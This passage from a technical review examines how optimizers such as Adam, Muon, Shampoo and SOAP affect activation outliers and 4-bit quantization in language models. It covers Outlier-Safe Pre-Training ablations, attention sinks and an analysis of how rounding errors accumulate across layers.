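where c is a constant, ‖H‖ and ‖P‖ are the largest factors by which H and P can stretch a vector, and ‖G‖ is the overall size of the gradient. An analogous bound holds for a per-coordinate optimizer, with its divisors in place of P. Zhang and Zhu assume equal learning rates and enough damping (a constant like ε) to make ‖P‖ no larger for SOAP than for the other optimizer. They conclude that kurtosis grows no faster under SOAP, apart from terms of order η³.

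This conclusion does not follow, because the argument compares upper limits on growth, not the growth itself. An optimizer with a lower limit can still produce more growth than one that stays far below a higher limit. The bound also does not depend on the direction of the axes. SOAP's advantage comes entirely from the assumption about ‖P‖, and a per-coordinate optimizer with smaller steps would have the same advantage. The bound leaves out the linear term, which dominated when He and colleagues trained with momentum.

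Zhang and Zhu tried other optimizers but measured outliers only for Adam and SOAP. Shampoo converged slightly faster than Adam but needed careful tuning to avoid divergence. Zhang and Zhu could not get Muon to train stably, even after trying different learning rates, momentum settings and ways of flattening the four-dimensional convolution weights into matrices.

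## Muon in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Muon on a Llama-style model about ten times the size of the models He and colleagues used to test SOAP. Its recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP), gave an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 with Adam. But OSP changes three things at once, and changing only the optimizer still gave an excess kurtosis of 1,575.12.

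### The three parts of the recipe

Muon trains the weight matrices of the hidden layers. The other two parts deal with the normalization gains and the embeddings, where ordinary Muon runs still treat the coordinates of the residual stream separately.

The second part is a normalization layer called SSNorm (single-scale RMSNorm), which computes

SSNorm(x) = γ · x/‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and γ is a single learned number in place of the usual separate gains. Park and colleagues first tried layers with no learned scale at all. One fixed scale made the activations so small early in training that convergence slowed down, and a scale of 1 made training unstable later on. A learned γ lets the size of the activations change during training, but it multiplies every coordinate equally.

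The third part concerns the embedding matrix, which OSP still trains with Adam. Orthogonalizing its updates would have reduced throughput by another 6%, and Muon's inventors had already found that models converge better with Adam there. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) gives some reasons why most Muon set-ups make the same choice. A batch touches some rows of the embedding matrix often and others rarely or never, so a rule designed for dense hidden matrices doesn't necessarily suit it. Normalization gains are vectors, so they have no singular values to equalize.

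To stop the embeddings trained with Adam from bringing the outliers back, OSP adds a learned d × d matrix P after the embedding layer, and another before the unembedding layer that produces the predictions. A token with embedding e enters the residual stream as Pe. Both matrices start out orthogonal, so at first they preserve the length of every vector they multiply. After training, they can be multiplied into the embedding and unembedding matrices, which leaves the standard architecture.

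### What the optimizers cost

Park and colleagues measured the resources four optimizers use on a cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips. In the table, D is the width of the residual stream, and memory covers the weights and the optimizer state.

| Optimizer | Tokens per second | Relative to Adam | Memory per layer | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4.07 million | 100% | 36D² | 2.5 minutes |
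| Muon | 3.99 million | 97.9% | 24D² | 3.8 minutes |
| Shampoo | 3.07 million | 75.5% | 112.7D² | 24.4 minutes |
| SOAP | not reported | not reported | 100.7D² | at least 3 hours |

The memory figures follow from the update rules. A Llama-style layer has four D × D attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices of size D × 8D/3, for a total of 12D² weights. Adam stores the weights, the momentum and the second moments, which takes 36D² values per layer. Muon doesn't store second moments, so it takes 24D², a third less.

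SOAP stores everything Adam does, plus a row matrix and a column matrix for each weight matrix and the eigenvectors of both. The row and column matrices together have 2D² entries for an attention matrix and (1 + 64/9)D² ≈ 8.1D² for a feed-forward matrix, because the longer side is squared. These matrices total 32.3D² per layer, and the eigenvectors double that to 64.7D². Adding Adam's 36D² gives the 100.7D² in the table. Shampoo's figure is exactly 12D² higher, which would fit an implementation with grafting, since grafting keeps extra statistics for a second optimizer.

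Training time depends on the number of steps as well as throughput. Xu notes that a matrix optimizer may need 20% fewer tokens while making each step 5% slower, which would still shorten training. Shampoo's 25% lower throughput would be offset if it reduced the number of steps by more than a quarter. The compilation times are also specific to this software and hardware, but Park and colleagues cite them as the reason they did not compare Muon extensively with Shampoo or SOAP.

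They seem to have trained at least one model with Shampoo. Their laboratory's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes dmis-lab's *OSP-1.4B-100B-Shampoo-SSNorm*, whose name indicates that the checkpoint was trained with Shampoo and the shared scale on 100 billion tokens. The paper has no results for it. Anyone with a suitable GPU could measure its kurtosis, which would be useful because the existing evidence on Shampoo comes from much smaller models.

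### The 100-billion-token ablation

To see what each part contributes, Park and colleagues trained six versions of the model, each on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, synthetic textbooks and Python code. Each batch had 4 million tokens, so a run took about 25,000 steps. The last two columns of the table give perplexity after rounding weights and activations to 4 bits, the first without further treatment and the second with a Hadamard transformation, a fixed rotation of the hidden units inside each feed-forward layer.

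| Model | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity, W4A4 | W4A4 with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 934.3 | 15.7 |
| Muon, also for the embeddings | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 1,000,000 | 24.5 |
| Muon + projection | 703.23 | 12.3 | 99.7 | 22.1 |
| Muon + shared scale | 66.69 | 11.2 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
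| Muon + shared scale + projection (OSP) | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

The near-Gaussian result came from the full recipe. Muon in its usual form, with Adam for the embeddings and a separate gain for each coordinate, reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. In the twentieth layer, the largest inputs to the feed-forward network were roughly 4, compared with roughly 2 under Adam.

The 13% reduction somewhat understates the change, because kurtosis has a ceiling. For a single vector it can't exceed the number of coordinates, here about 2,048, and both models are close to that limit. If each token has one outlying coordinate and the rest look Gaussian, an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 corresponds to an outlier about 180 times the typical size of the other coordinates, and 1,575.12 to one about 120 times. On the same assumption, 703.23, 361.35 and 66.69 correspond to outliers of about 54, 39 and 21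 times the typical size. These conversions are rough. Park and colleagues do not specify how they average over layers and tokens, so a few extreme first tokens could account for much of a high score. The table also has only one value per setting, with no estimate of how much it varies between random seeds.

Separate gains seem to do more harm than Adam-trained embeddings. Replacing the gains with a shared scale cut excess kurtosis by a factor of 24, compared with 2.2 for adding the projection and 4.4 for training the embeddings with Muon. This agrees with the OrthoAdam experiments, in which restoring separate gains brought kurtosis back to the level of ordinary Adam. It agrees less well with the SOAP results, in which kurtosis was much lower in a small model that kept its LayerNorm gains. The optimizers, measures and model sizes all differ, so it's hard to say why the gains mattered so much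 less with SOAP.

The model that also used Muon for the embeddings is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that per-coordinate optimizers cause outliers. Its excess kurtosis was 361, although none of its weight matrices had a separate divisor for each entry. The gains alone are apparently enough to make the axes special, even when an equivariant optimizer trains the matrices.

### Why the last step is so large

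The shared scale and the projection together reduced excess kurtosis from 1,575 to 0.04. If each had reduced it by a fixed factor, it would have fallen only to about 30. Park and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that once outliers begin to form anywhere in the network, they spread through the rest of it. Their training curves fit this account, since kurtosis stayed near zero throughout training only in the run with all three parts.

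This is plausible, because a large value in the residual stream persists until a later layer cancels it. Sun and colleagues traced massive activations in several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They found that one or two early blocks write the extreme values, the following blocks contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to those coordinates, and a few blocks near the end cancel them. An outlier that starts in the embeddings could reach most of the network in the same way.

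The symmetry argument gives a somewhat different explanation, and it predicts the 0.04. If we rotate the residual stream by Q, the projection matrix P becomes QP, but the embedding e stays the same because it is no longer a vector in the stream. Adam therefore receives the same gradients for e and takes the same steps. It still works along coordinate axes, but these belong to a separate space, and P initially maps them to directions unrelated to the stream's axes. This assumes that P starts as a random orthogonal matrix and that Muon trains it. The second assumption fits the paper, which reserves Adam for the embedding layers. The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues separated Adam's axes from the stream's in a similar way.

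With the projection and a single scale in every normalization layer, the loss, the initial weights and the optimizer are all symmetric across directions in the stream, so excess kurtosis should be close to 0, however large the activations are. The other four Muon models lack this full symmetry. In three of them, separate gains break the symmetry of the loss. In the fourth, which has only the shared scale, Adam acts directly on the stream's coordinates through the embeddings. Outliers are therefore possible in all four, but their size can't be predicted from symmetry alone, which leaves unexplained why 703 is higher than 361.

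If outliers in the partial versions spread from the embeddings, as the propagation account holds, kurtosis should be high from the first layer on. The symmetry argument requires only that the gains or the embeddings distinguish the axes from other directions, so outliers could first appear much deeper in the network. Measuring kurtosis layer by layer in the model with only the shared scale would help to decide between the two explanations.

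The symmetry argument also suggests a simpler recipe that combines the shared scale with Muon for the embeddings and needs no projection. A model trained this way should have an excess kurtosis near 0 as well, but Park and colleagues did not train one. Another option would be an embedding update that respects the symmetry without full orthogonalization, such as rescaling each token's row as a whole. Xu describes recent work that uses this principle to choose the update rule for each type of layer.

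### The missing Adam runs

The ablation has no Adam model with the shared scale, the projection or both, so it can't show how much of the fall to 0.04 depends on Muon. The only direct comparison of the two optimizers is between 1,818.56 and 1,575.12, in models that have both of the other sources of outliers.

Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues both found heavy tails under Adam in models with a single shared gain, which suggests that Adam would have kept its outliers here too. The projection should not help Adam much either, because Adam would train P and every other matrix that writes to the stream along the stream's own axes. So Muon, or another equivariant optimizer, is probably necessary for the last step. But this inference combines models with different data, sizes and measures, and it does not show how much Muon contributed. An Adam model with the shared scale might have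 scored 1,000 or 100, and if it scored 100, most of the improvement from 1,818 to 67 would come from the normalization layer.

The runs also had different maximum learning rates, 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. These rates are not directly comparable, since the two optimizers produce steps of different sizes, but 0.005 is high for Adam, five times the rate at which He and colleagues saw strong outliers in smaller models. Park and colleagues also held the rate at its maximum for most of training and lowered it only during the last 20% of steps. Either choice could have raised Adam's kurtosis. A better-tuned Adam baseline might have scored below 1,818, though a score near zero is very unlikely.

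### A trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained two models on one trillion tokens, one with Adam and the standard architecture and the other with OSP. Excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout the OSP run, which lasted about 250,000 steps. This is stronger evidence than the shorter runs because outliers can take a long time to develop, as the slow growth of the first token's vector in OLMo-7B shows.

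With 4-bit weights and activations, the OSP model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and the Adam model averaged 26.5. Twelve open models of similar size, all with standard architectures, scored between 26.2 and 29.3. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score close to 26, so 4-bit rounding had essentially erased the Adam-trained models' ability to answer them.

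Before quantization, however, the Adam model scored higher than the OSP model, averaging 45.9 against 44.4 and leading on nine of the ten benchmarks. In the 100-billion-token runs, the two had been nearly level, at 41.5 and 41.4. The OSP model also lost 8.7 points in quantization. Its score fell from 10.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 22.4 to 7.8 on TriviaQA.

The advantage also depends on how one quantizes. Rounding each number to the nearest step is the crudest method, and there are several better ones:

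| 4-bit method | Adam, perplexity | OSP, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| With a rotation inside the feed-forward layers | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| With GPTQ, which chooses the rounding of weights to limit the error | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
| With QuaRot, which rotates the stream as well | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| With SpinQuant, which learns the rotations | 14.94 | 13.66 |

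Rotating the residual stream after training recovers almost all the performance the Adam model loses to quantization, as we would expect if its main problem was a large component along a coordinate axis. OSP keeps a small lead with every method, but its advantage with SpinQuant is 1.3 points of perplexity rather than the difference between a usable model and a useless one.

Kurtosis was a poor guide to 4-bit accuracy among the partial versions of the recipe. The model with Muon for the embeddings had less than a quarter of the excess kurtosis of the ordinary Muon model, but its perplexity after simple rounding was about a thousand times higher. When Park and colleagues added the feed-forward rotation to the ordinary Muon model, its perplexity was 15.7, the second-best result in the ablation, despite an excess kurtosis of 1,575. The model with only the shared scale had a much lower kurtosis,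 66.69, but a worse perplexity, 33.7.

### Extreme values inside the feed-forward layers

The OSP model's residual stream had no outliers, but some of its other activations were very large. Park and colleagues published histograms of the inputs to each weight matrix after a trillion tokens. In layer 22, the histogram's axis for the inputs to the last feed-forward matrix, which are the layer's hidden units, extends to 5,000 for the OSP model and 80 for the Adam model. In layers 1, 7 and 15, the OSP model had smaller values than the Adam model. In layer 1, for example, they reached about 17, compared with 100 for Adam.

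This means the model still has outliers, but it doesn't contradict the symmetry argument, which covers only the residual stream. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes its units special whichever optimizer is used. Park and colleagues report no activations more than six standard deviations from the mean in any component they examined, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden unit near 5,000 unless they left these inputs out.

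The hidden units probably explain much of OSP's remaining quantization error. Rotating them cut the model's 4-bit perplexity from 45.92 to 19.27. They may also explain why its 4-bit perplexity with simple rounding rose from about 19 after 100 billion training tokens to 46 after a trillion, even though kurtosis in the residual stream hadn't changed.

Such a large value may come from the cancelling step that Sun and colleagues observed near the end of other models. If some token in the OSP model carried a very long vector spread over many coordinates, a late layer would need large values in its hidden units to remove it, and kurtosis in the stream would not reveal the vector or its removal. This is speculation, but someone could check it with the published weights by measuring the length of each token's vector from layer to layer.

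### Attention sinks without massive activations

Park and colleagues still found attention sinks in the OSP model, which they identified by counting cases in which a head's attention to the initial tokens exceeded a threshold. The Adam model had both sinks and massive activations, with the massive activations mostly at delimiters and similar tokens.

This is relevant to an older explanation of outliers, which they attribute to Bondarenko and colleagues (2023). When an attention head has nothing useful to add, it directs nearly all its attention to a sink. Softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing their logits (the scores before softmax) further down. On this account, the network develops extreme activations to produce extreme logits.

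A head can do the same with moderate logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Suppose the first token has a logit of 0 and each of 1,000 other tokens has a logit of −10. The first token's share of the attention is then 1/(1 + 1,000e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 96%. If the logits are 5 and −5 instead, the difference is still 10, so the share is unchanged.

Park and colleagues found that in the sink heads of the Adam model, the queries and keys had their large values in the same few channels, and most tokens had negative logits. In the OSP model, the large values were spread over many channels, and positive and negative logits were more evenly balanced. They conclude that sinks do not inherently cause massive activations, and that a model whose training already favours a few large channels will tend to use them to push logits down, while other models learn another way to make a head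 do nothing. They call this analysis preliminary. It compares two finished models that differ in optimizer, normalization and embeddings, so it can't show which difference changed the logits.

Other researchers have separated sinks from massive activations without changing the optimizer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes V-scale, a method that weakens the gradients through an attention layer's value vectors. The method suppresses massive activations but not the sinks. Sun and colleagues could suppress either one without harming the model's language performance, and they attribute the frequent overlap between the two to the Pre-Norm arrangement.

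*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) takes the opposite view and argues that massive activations cause sinks. At a particular layer, the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large, and after normalization it looks almost the same whatever the text. Its keys and queries are then nearly constant too, which makes it an easy target for attention. Consistent with this, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama, but never after them. It nevertheless concludes that the direction of causation depends on the architecture.

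The OSP model has sinks without massive activations, so the strict view that sinks require them seems to be wrong. A weaker version could still hold, in which the mechanism needs only a long, nearly constant first-token vector that can point in any direction. Qiu and colleagues describe how a massive activation leaves a normalized vector with almost all its length in one or two coordinates, which then selects the matching columns of the key matrix. A constant vector spread across many coordinates would select a fixed mixture of columns and produce an equally constant key. Tests for large individual coordinates, such as kurtosis and the six-standard-deviation rule, would miss it. Muon may therefore have changed only the direction of the vector that causes the sinks, much as OrthoAdam seems to have done in the GPT-2 models.

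## Six optimizers compared at equal loss

Most of the experiments so far compare Adam with one or two alternatives, each in a different architecture. In 2025, Vlassis and colleagues trained one architecture with six optimizers, measured the outliers and rounded the models to 4 bits. Shampoo had greatly reduced outliers in He and colleagues' small models. It produced the largest outliers in this comparison, but also the most accurate quantized models at most sizes.

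### Six optimizers, one architecture

The six optimizers are AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, Scion and PSGD. Scion orthogonalizes its momentum the same way Muon does. PSGD (preconditioned stochastic gradient descent) multiplies the gradient by a matrix on each side, like Shampoo, but finds those matrices differently. Of the six, only AdamW gives each hidden-layer weight its own divisor in the original coordinates.

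Vlassis and colleagues trained models that follow the design of OLMo2, an open language model, and range from 50 million parameters in 4 blocks to 1.5 billion in 25. They used roughly 20 tokens of web text per parameter, or 30 billion tokens for the largest model. They tuned each optimizer's constants on the smallest model, then tried eight learning rates for every combination of optimizer and size up to 760 million parameters. At 1.5 billion, they trained only with AdamW, Muon and Shampoo, and searched around the best learning rates from the 760-million-parameter models. This tuning makes their AdamW baseline more credible than the one in Park and colleagues' ablation, which used a single, rather high learning rate.

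With tuned learning rates and no quantization, Muon produced the best models at 350 million parameters and above. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Muon model averaged 69.19% on three multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 68.16% for Shampoo and 67.93% for AdamW.

A better model may degrade more when quantized simply because it has more performance to lose. To avoid this, the quantization tests compare models at a "common loss", the lowest validation loss that all the optimizers could reach within the token budget. This loss therefore depends on the slowest optimizer, and was 2.75 for the 760-million-parameter models and 2.57 for the largest.

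### Outliers at the end of the network

MMR, the ratio of a token's largest activation to its median activation, rose with the learning rate under every optimizer. Muon consistently had the lowest MMR. In the plots for the 760-million-parameter model, the MMR axis runs from about 60 to 105 for Muon and from 80 to 160 for Scion. For the other four, the top of the axis is between 1,500 and 3,000, although their values at the best learning rates were much lower. At the common loss, Shampoo had the highest MMR of the six.

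All of these measurements come from the end of the network. The comparison with quantized accuracy uses the output of the last transformer block. The learning-rate plots use the input to "the last linear layer (before head)", where the head is the unembedding layer. That phrase could mean the unembedding itself or the last feed-forward matrix, whose inputs are hidden units, not coordinates of the residual stream. The feed-forward matrix seems less likely because its inputs come from a squared ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If more than half the units were zero, the median would be zero and the ratio undefined.

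Even Muon's MMR values are high compared with the value of about 5.3 for a randomly rotated vector with 1,920 coordinates, the width of this model. If the measurements are of the residual stream, all six optimizers left a privileged basis at the end of the network, including those whose hidden-layer updates are rotation equivariant. As in Park and colleagues' ordinary Muon model, the separate normalization gains could be responsible, and so could the embeddings if AdamW trained them.

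The symmetry argument doesn't explain why Muon and Scion had so much smaller outliers than Shampoo and SOAP. One difference is that only Muon and Scion set all the singular values of their steps to 1. If a matrix that writes to the stream has at least as many columns as rows, every row of an orthogonalized step has the same length, so no coordinate of the stream gets a larger update than another. Shampoo and SOAP don't guarantee this. Orthogonalization might slow the growth of outliers once the gains or embeddings have made some coordinates special, even though equivariance can no longer rule them out. This is an inference from the update rules, and the experiments don't test it.

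### Why Shampoo might have given opposite results

He and colleagues' experiments, which used a close relative of Shampoo, differ from these in many ways:

| | Low kurtosis (2024) | High MMR (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo variant | AdaFactor in Shampoo's eigenbasis | Shampoo with stored first and second moments |
| Model | 130M parameters, 6 blocks | 50M to 1.5B parameters, 4 to 25 blocks |
| Normalization | before each layer, no learned gains | after each layer, one gain per coordinate |
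| Final normalization before the unembedding | no | yes |
| Normalized queries and keys | no | yes |
| Embedding and unembedding | separate matrices | one shared matrix |
| Place of measurement | residual stream at every block | end of the last block |
| Metric | neuron-RMS kurtosis | per-token MMR and kurtosis |
| Learning rate | 0.001 for all optimizers | tuned for each optimizer |

Neither group varied these one at a time, so each is only a candidate explanation, but some are more plausible than others.

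The Shampoo variant can't fully explain the conflict, because SOAP shows a similar one. SOAP gave low kurtosis in 2024, yet its MMR in the 760-million-parameter model rose far above the Gaussian level. The stored second moments suggest that the 2025 version of Shampoo used grafting. Grafting with one step size per layer could change the effective learning rate, and with it the MMR, without favouring any coordinate.

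The normalization gains are a stronger candidate. An OLMo2 layer normalizes its output, multiplies each coordinate by its own gain γⱼ and adds the result to the stream. A large γⱼ therefore adds a large value to coordinate j, whichever optimizer trains the weight matrices. The models that had low kurtosis under the Shampoo variant had no gains. But SOAP also reduced kurtosis in OPT-125m, which has gains, although they scale each layer's input rather than its output.

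The final normalization may also contribute. He and colleagues added a LayerNorm just before the unembedding layer of a model trained with AdamW, which had no other normalization of the residual stream. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks but hardly changed in earlier ones. If the same happens with Shampoo, measuring only the end of an OLMo2 model would capture the effect where it is strongest.

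Two of the other differences seem to work in the wrong direction. Normalizing queries and keys lowered kurtosis in He and colleagues' tests. In one pair of 130-million-parameter models, it reduced peak kurtosis from 64 to 2.5, though the 64 varied greatly between seeds. They also found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers, so measuring only there should make outliers look smaller. Both findings come from models trained with AdamW and may not hold for Shampoo.

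The choice of metric is probably not enough either. He and colleagues found that MMR and neuron-RMS kurtosis were highly correlated in their models, and Vlassis and colleagues found similar patterns in per-token kurtosis and MMR. Sharing one matrix between the embedding and unembedding layers is harder to assess. The same matrix then produces the first vector in the stream and is applied to the last one, so any preference for particular coordinates could affect both ends of the network.

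A useful next experiment would be to train both versions of Shampoo in an OLMo2 model, with separate gains and with one shared gain, and measure outliers in every layer. If the gains cause the outliers, the shared gain should largely remove them, unless the embeddings bring them back.

### Accuracy after 4-bit rounding

For post-training quantization, Vlassis and colleagues rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits (W4A4), with one absmax scale per row and no rotation. The table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks, where random guessing would score about 33%. The last column is an error measure explained in the next subsection.

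| Optimizer | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.5B | Relative output error, 760M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.15 | 49.23 | 59.22 | 62.51 | 0.230 |
| Muon | 45.23 | 47.42 | 50.00 | 47.75 | 0.569 |
| PSGD | 47.39 | 50.09 | 52.11 | not trained | 0.299 |
| Scion | 46.04 | 49.80 | 53.74 | not trained | 0.265 |
| Shampoo | 45.68 | 53.93 | 59.26 | 63.88 | 0.168 |
| SOAP | 46.35 | 49.08 | 46.22 | not trained | 0.911 |

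Muon's weakness appears only in larger models. It was slightly ahead of AdamW at 125 million parameters but almost 15 points behind at 1.5 billion, where its quantized model was barely better than the one with 350 million. The damage is clearer in the test losses of the quantized 1.5-billion-parameter models, which were 3.64 for Shampoo (a perplexity of about 38), 3.77 for AdamW (about 43) and 9.73 for Muon (about 17,000). All three had a perplexity of about 13 before quantization, so quantization badly damaged even the Shampoo model.

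The evidence for Shampoo's lead is weaker than the evidence for Muon's failure. At 760 million parameters, Shampoo beat AdamW by only 0.04 points. At 500 million, it had the best accuracy of the six but also the worst test loss, 5.22 against AdamW's 3.73. Each setting has only one value, so it is hard to know how much of this is noise.

Across the six 760-million-parameter models, the correlation with quantized accuracy was 0.62 for MMR and 0.70 for kurtosis, so models with larger outliers tended to be more accurate. If outliers determined the loss of accuracy, these correlations should have been negative. With only six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance, and Vlassis and colleagues treat them as showing no useful relationship.

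### How rounding errors build up

MMR describes one vector at one place, but a quantized network makes a new error at every layer and passes on the errors from earlier layers. To separate the two, Vlassis and colleagues compare the original activations h_ℓ after module ℓ with the activations h_ℓ + Δh_ℓ of the quantized network. They split the difference into two parts:

Δh_ℓ = a_ℓ + b_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the change that comes from the altered input, and b_ℓ is the change that comes from quantizing the module itself. The size of each part depends on which change one makes first, so they average over both orders. The squared relative error is then

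R_ℓ = ‖Δh_ℓ‖²/‖h_ℓ‖² = A_ℓ + B_ℓ + C_ℓ

where A_ℓ = ‖a_ℓ‖²/‖h_ℓ‖² is the accumulated error, B_ℓ = ‖b_ℓ‖²/‖h_ℓ‖² is the new error, and C_ℓ = 2⟨a_ℓ, b_ℓ⟩/‖h_ℓ‖² is the interaction between them. The interaction term is positive when the old and new errors point in similar directions and negative when they partly cancel.

In the 760-million-parameter models, the accumulated error made up most of R_ℓ almost everywhere. A large outlier can increase the new error at its own layer, but this is usually a small part of the total. What matters more is how strongly each module amplifies the error it receives, which the gain measures:

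G_ℓ = A_ℓ/R_(ℓ−1)

(This gain is unrelated to the learned gains in normalization layers.) For a linear layer with weights W, the gain is exactly the product of two ratios. The first is the square of W's largest singular value after rounding divided by its largest singular value before rounding, where "after rounding" means with half of the rounding error added to W, because of the averaging. This ratio was close to 1 for every optimizer. The second compares how strongly the layer stretches the incoming error with how strongly it stretches the activations, each relative to the most it could stretch any vector.

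For example, take W = diag(3, 1) and ignore the rounding of the weights. If the activations are (0, 10) and the error is (1, 0), the relative error going in is 1/100. The layer triples the error but leaves the activations unchanged, so the relative error coming out is 9/100 and the gain is 9. If the activations are (10, 0) and the error is (0, 1), the gain is 1/9. The incoming error has the same size in both cases but a different direction.

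Muon had the highest gains in linear layers, while AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Under AdamW and Shampoo, the errors pointed more towards directions that the weights stretch weakly. Vlassis and colleagues suggest that Muon's high gains may explain why it lost so much accuracy despite its low MMR, but they don't explain why its weights amplify errors this way. Muon's equal singular values can't be a direct cause, because a weight matrix with equal singular values would stretch errors and activations alike and have a gain of 1.

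The relative error at the network's output, R_L, had a correlation of −0.89 with quantized accuracy, much stronger than that of MMR or kurtosis. But computing R_L requires running the quantized network, so it is more a diagnosis than a prediction. The correlation was also measured on just six models, all of the same size.

Large outliers can also make the relative error look small at intermediate layers. The vector in the earlier example has one coordinate of 30 and 999 coordinates of ±1. Rounding it to 4 bits preserves the outlier and sets everything else to zero, so R = 999/1,899 ≈ 0.53. If the outlier were 300, rounding would destroy the same 999 values, but R would be only 999/90,999 ≈ 0.011. The relative error would rise only when a later layer removed the outlier. A low R_ℓ partway through a network therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the information has survived.

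The evidence against MMR is also incomplete, because Vlassis and colleagues compared accuracy with outliers at the end of the last block, after nearly all of the errors had accumulated. Outliers in earlier layers might predict accuracy better, since new errors there still have to pass through more modules. Their results show that outliers at the end of the network predict accuracy poorly, and make it doubtful that measuring any other single layer would work well.

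Quantized accuracy therefore can't replace measuring the outliers when we want to know what causes a privileged basis. From the accuracies alone, we might conclude that Shampoo prevents outliers and Muon causes them, but the measured MMR supports the opposite conclusion. Quantized accuracy depends on the weights, the directions of the errors and the number of layers as well as on the axes. A direct test is to measure kurtosis or MMR at every layer and compare it with the value after a random rotation. Xu lists outlier statistics and ease of quantization as a single criterion for judging an optimizer, but they should probably be separate criteria.

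### Training with 4-bit arithmetic

In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded numbers as it trains, so it can adapt to the rounding errors. Vlassis and colleagues used a method called QuEST, which applies a Hadamard rotation to the weights and inputs of each linear layer before rounding them to 4 bits, and keeps the backward pass in higher precision. Muon no longer failed, but at 1.5 billion parameters its accuracy was 2.11 points lower than with ordinary training, compared with drops of 1.11 for AdamW and 0.82 for Shampoo. Shampoo had the smallest relative loss at the three largest sizes, and AdamW or SOAP had the smallest at the other three. The team also fitted a scaling law in which a model with N parameters trained in 4 bits behaves like a full-precision model with ρN parameters. The estimates of ρ were 0.879 for Shampoo, 0.863 for AdamW, 0.856 for Scion, 0.852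 for Muon, 0.822 for SOAP and 0.739 for PSGD. The gap between Shampoo and AdamW is smaller than the 0.018 uncertainty in Shampoo's estimate. Because the rotation spreads outliers over many coordinates before rounding, these results are even weaker evidence about the basis than the post-training ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, each training step with Shampoo also took 27% longer than with AdamW and used 91 GB of memory instead of 66.

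### Other evidence on the ranking

Park and colleagues got a different ranking at almost the same model size. Their ordinary Muon model degraded much less than their Adam model under simple 4-bit rounding. Both groups rounded weights and activations to the nearest step, but their models differ in architecture, training data and learning rates. At least one of these differences seems to affect which optimizer gives the more robust model.

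The stage of training may matter as well. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) used GPTQ to quantize checkpoints saved during the training of several open language models. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the quantization error stayed fairly constant over most of the 11 trillion training tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate decayed. In 160-million-parameter models the researchers trained themselves, the error after the decay was about the same whether training had lasted 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

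The learning-rate schedule could affect a comparison at equal loss. A fast optimizer reaches the common loss early, so if its checkpoint came from the middle of a run, its learning rate would still have been relatively high. Based on Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results, a higher learning rate should have helped Muon and hurt AdamW, but the opposite happened at 1.5 billion parameters. The schedule is therefore unlikely to explain Muon's failure.

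Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that, all else equal, a higher learning rate reduces quantization error. Since higher learning rates raised MMR under all six optimizers, raising the learning rate could both enlarge outliers and make the model easier to quantize. But GPTQ rounds only the weights, so activation outliers should matter less in those tests than in W4A4.

Muon withstood quantization about as well as AdamW in a small comparison from October 2026. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, by 10.96% with Muon and 11.12% with AdamW, averaged over three training seeds. This is compatible with the 2025 results, in which Muon also matched or beat AdamW at the two smallest model sizes. Perplexity rose most with the SGD-based methods, although SGD left almost no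 outliers in experiments by Caples and Neuhaus and by Kaul and colleagues.

Results for training at very low precision are closer to QuEST's. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026), which gradually lowers the number of bits during training, reports that Muon converged about as fast as AdamW and reached similar or slightly worse perplexity. Muon ran with AdamW's learning-rate schedule, so tuning might have improved its results.

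## Muon in fine-tuning and in large pretraining runs

The symmetry argument implies that an equivariant optimizer should not create outliers in a model trained from random weights. A model pretrained with Adam already has outliers when fine-tuning begins, and whether fine-tuning with Muon would remove them is a separate question.

### Why Muon should leave existing outliers in place

The symmetry argument's assumption about the initial weights fails when the pretrained weights already have an outlier in one particular coordinate. Equivariance then only guarantees that Muon treats a large component along an axis exactly as it would treat the same component in an oblique direction. Muon does not favor the axes, but it also does not counteract an existing alignment with them, and the same is true of SGD after a switch from Adam partway through training.

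If rotating the residual stream leaves the loss unchanged, the slope of the loss along any such rotation is zero, so the loss doesn't push the outlier away from its axis. In a model with a separate normalization gain for each coordinate, the loss may even hold the outlier in place. Qiu and colleagues reported a gain of 0.006 on a coordinate with a very large value. If part of that value moved to coordinates with gains near 1, it would enter the next layer more than 150 times as strongly.

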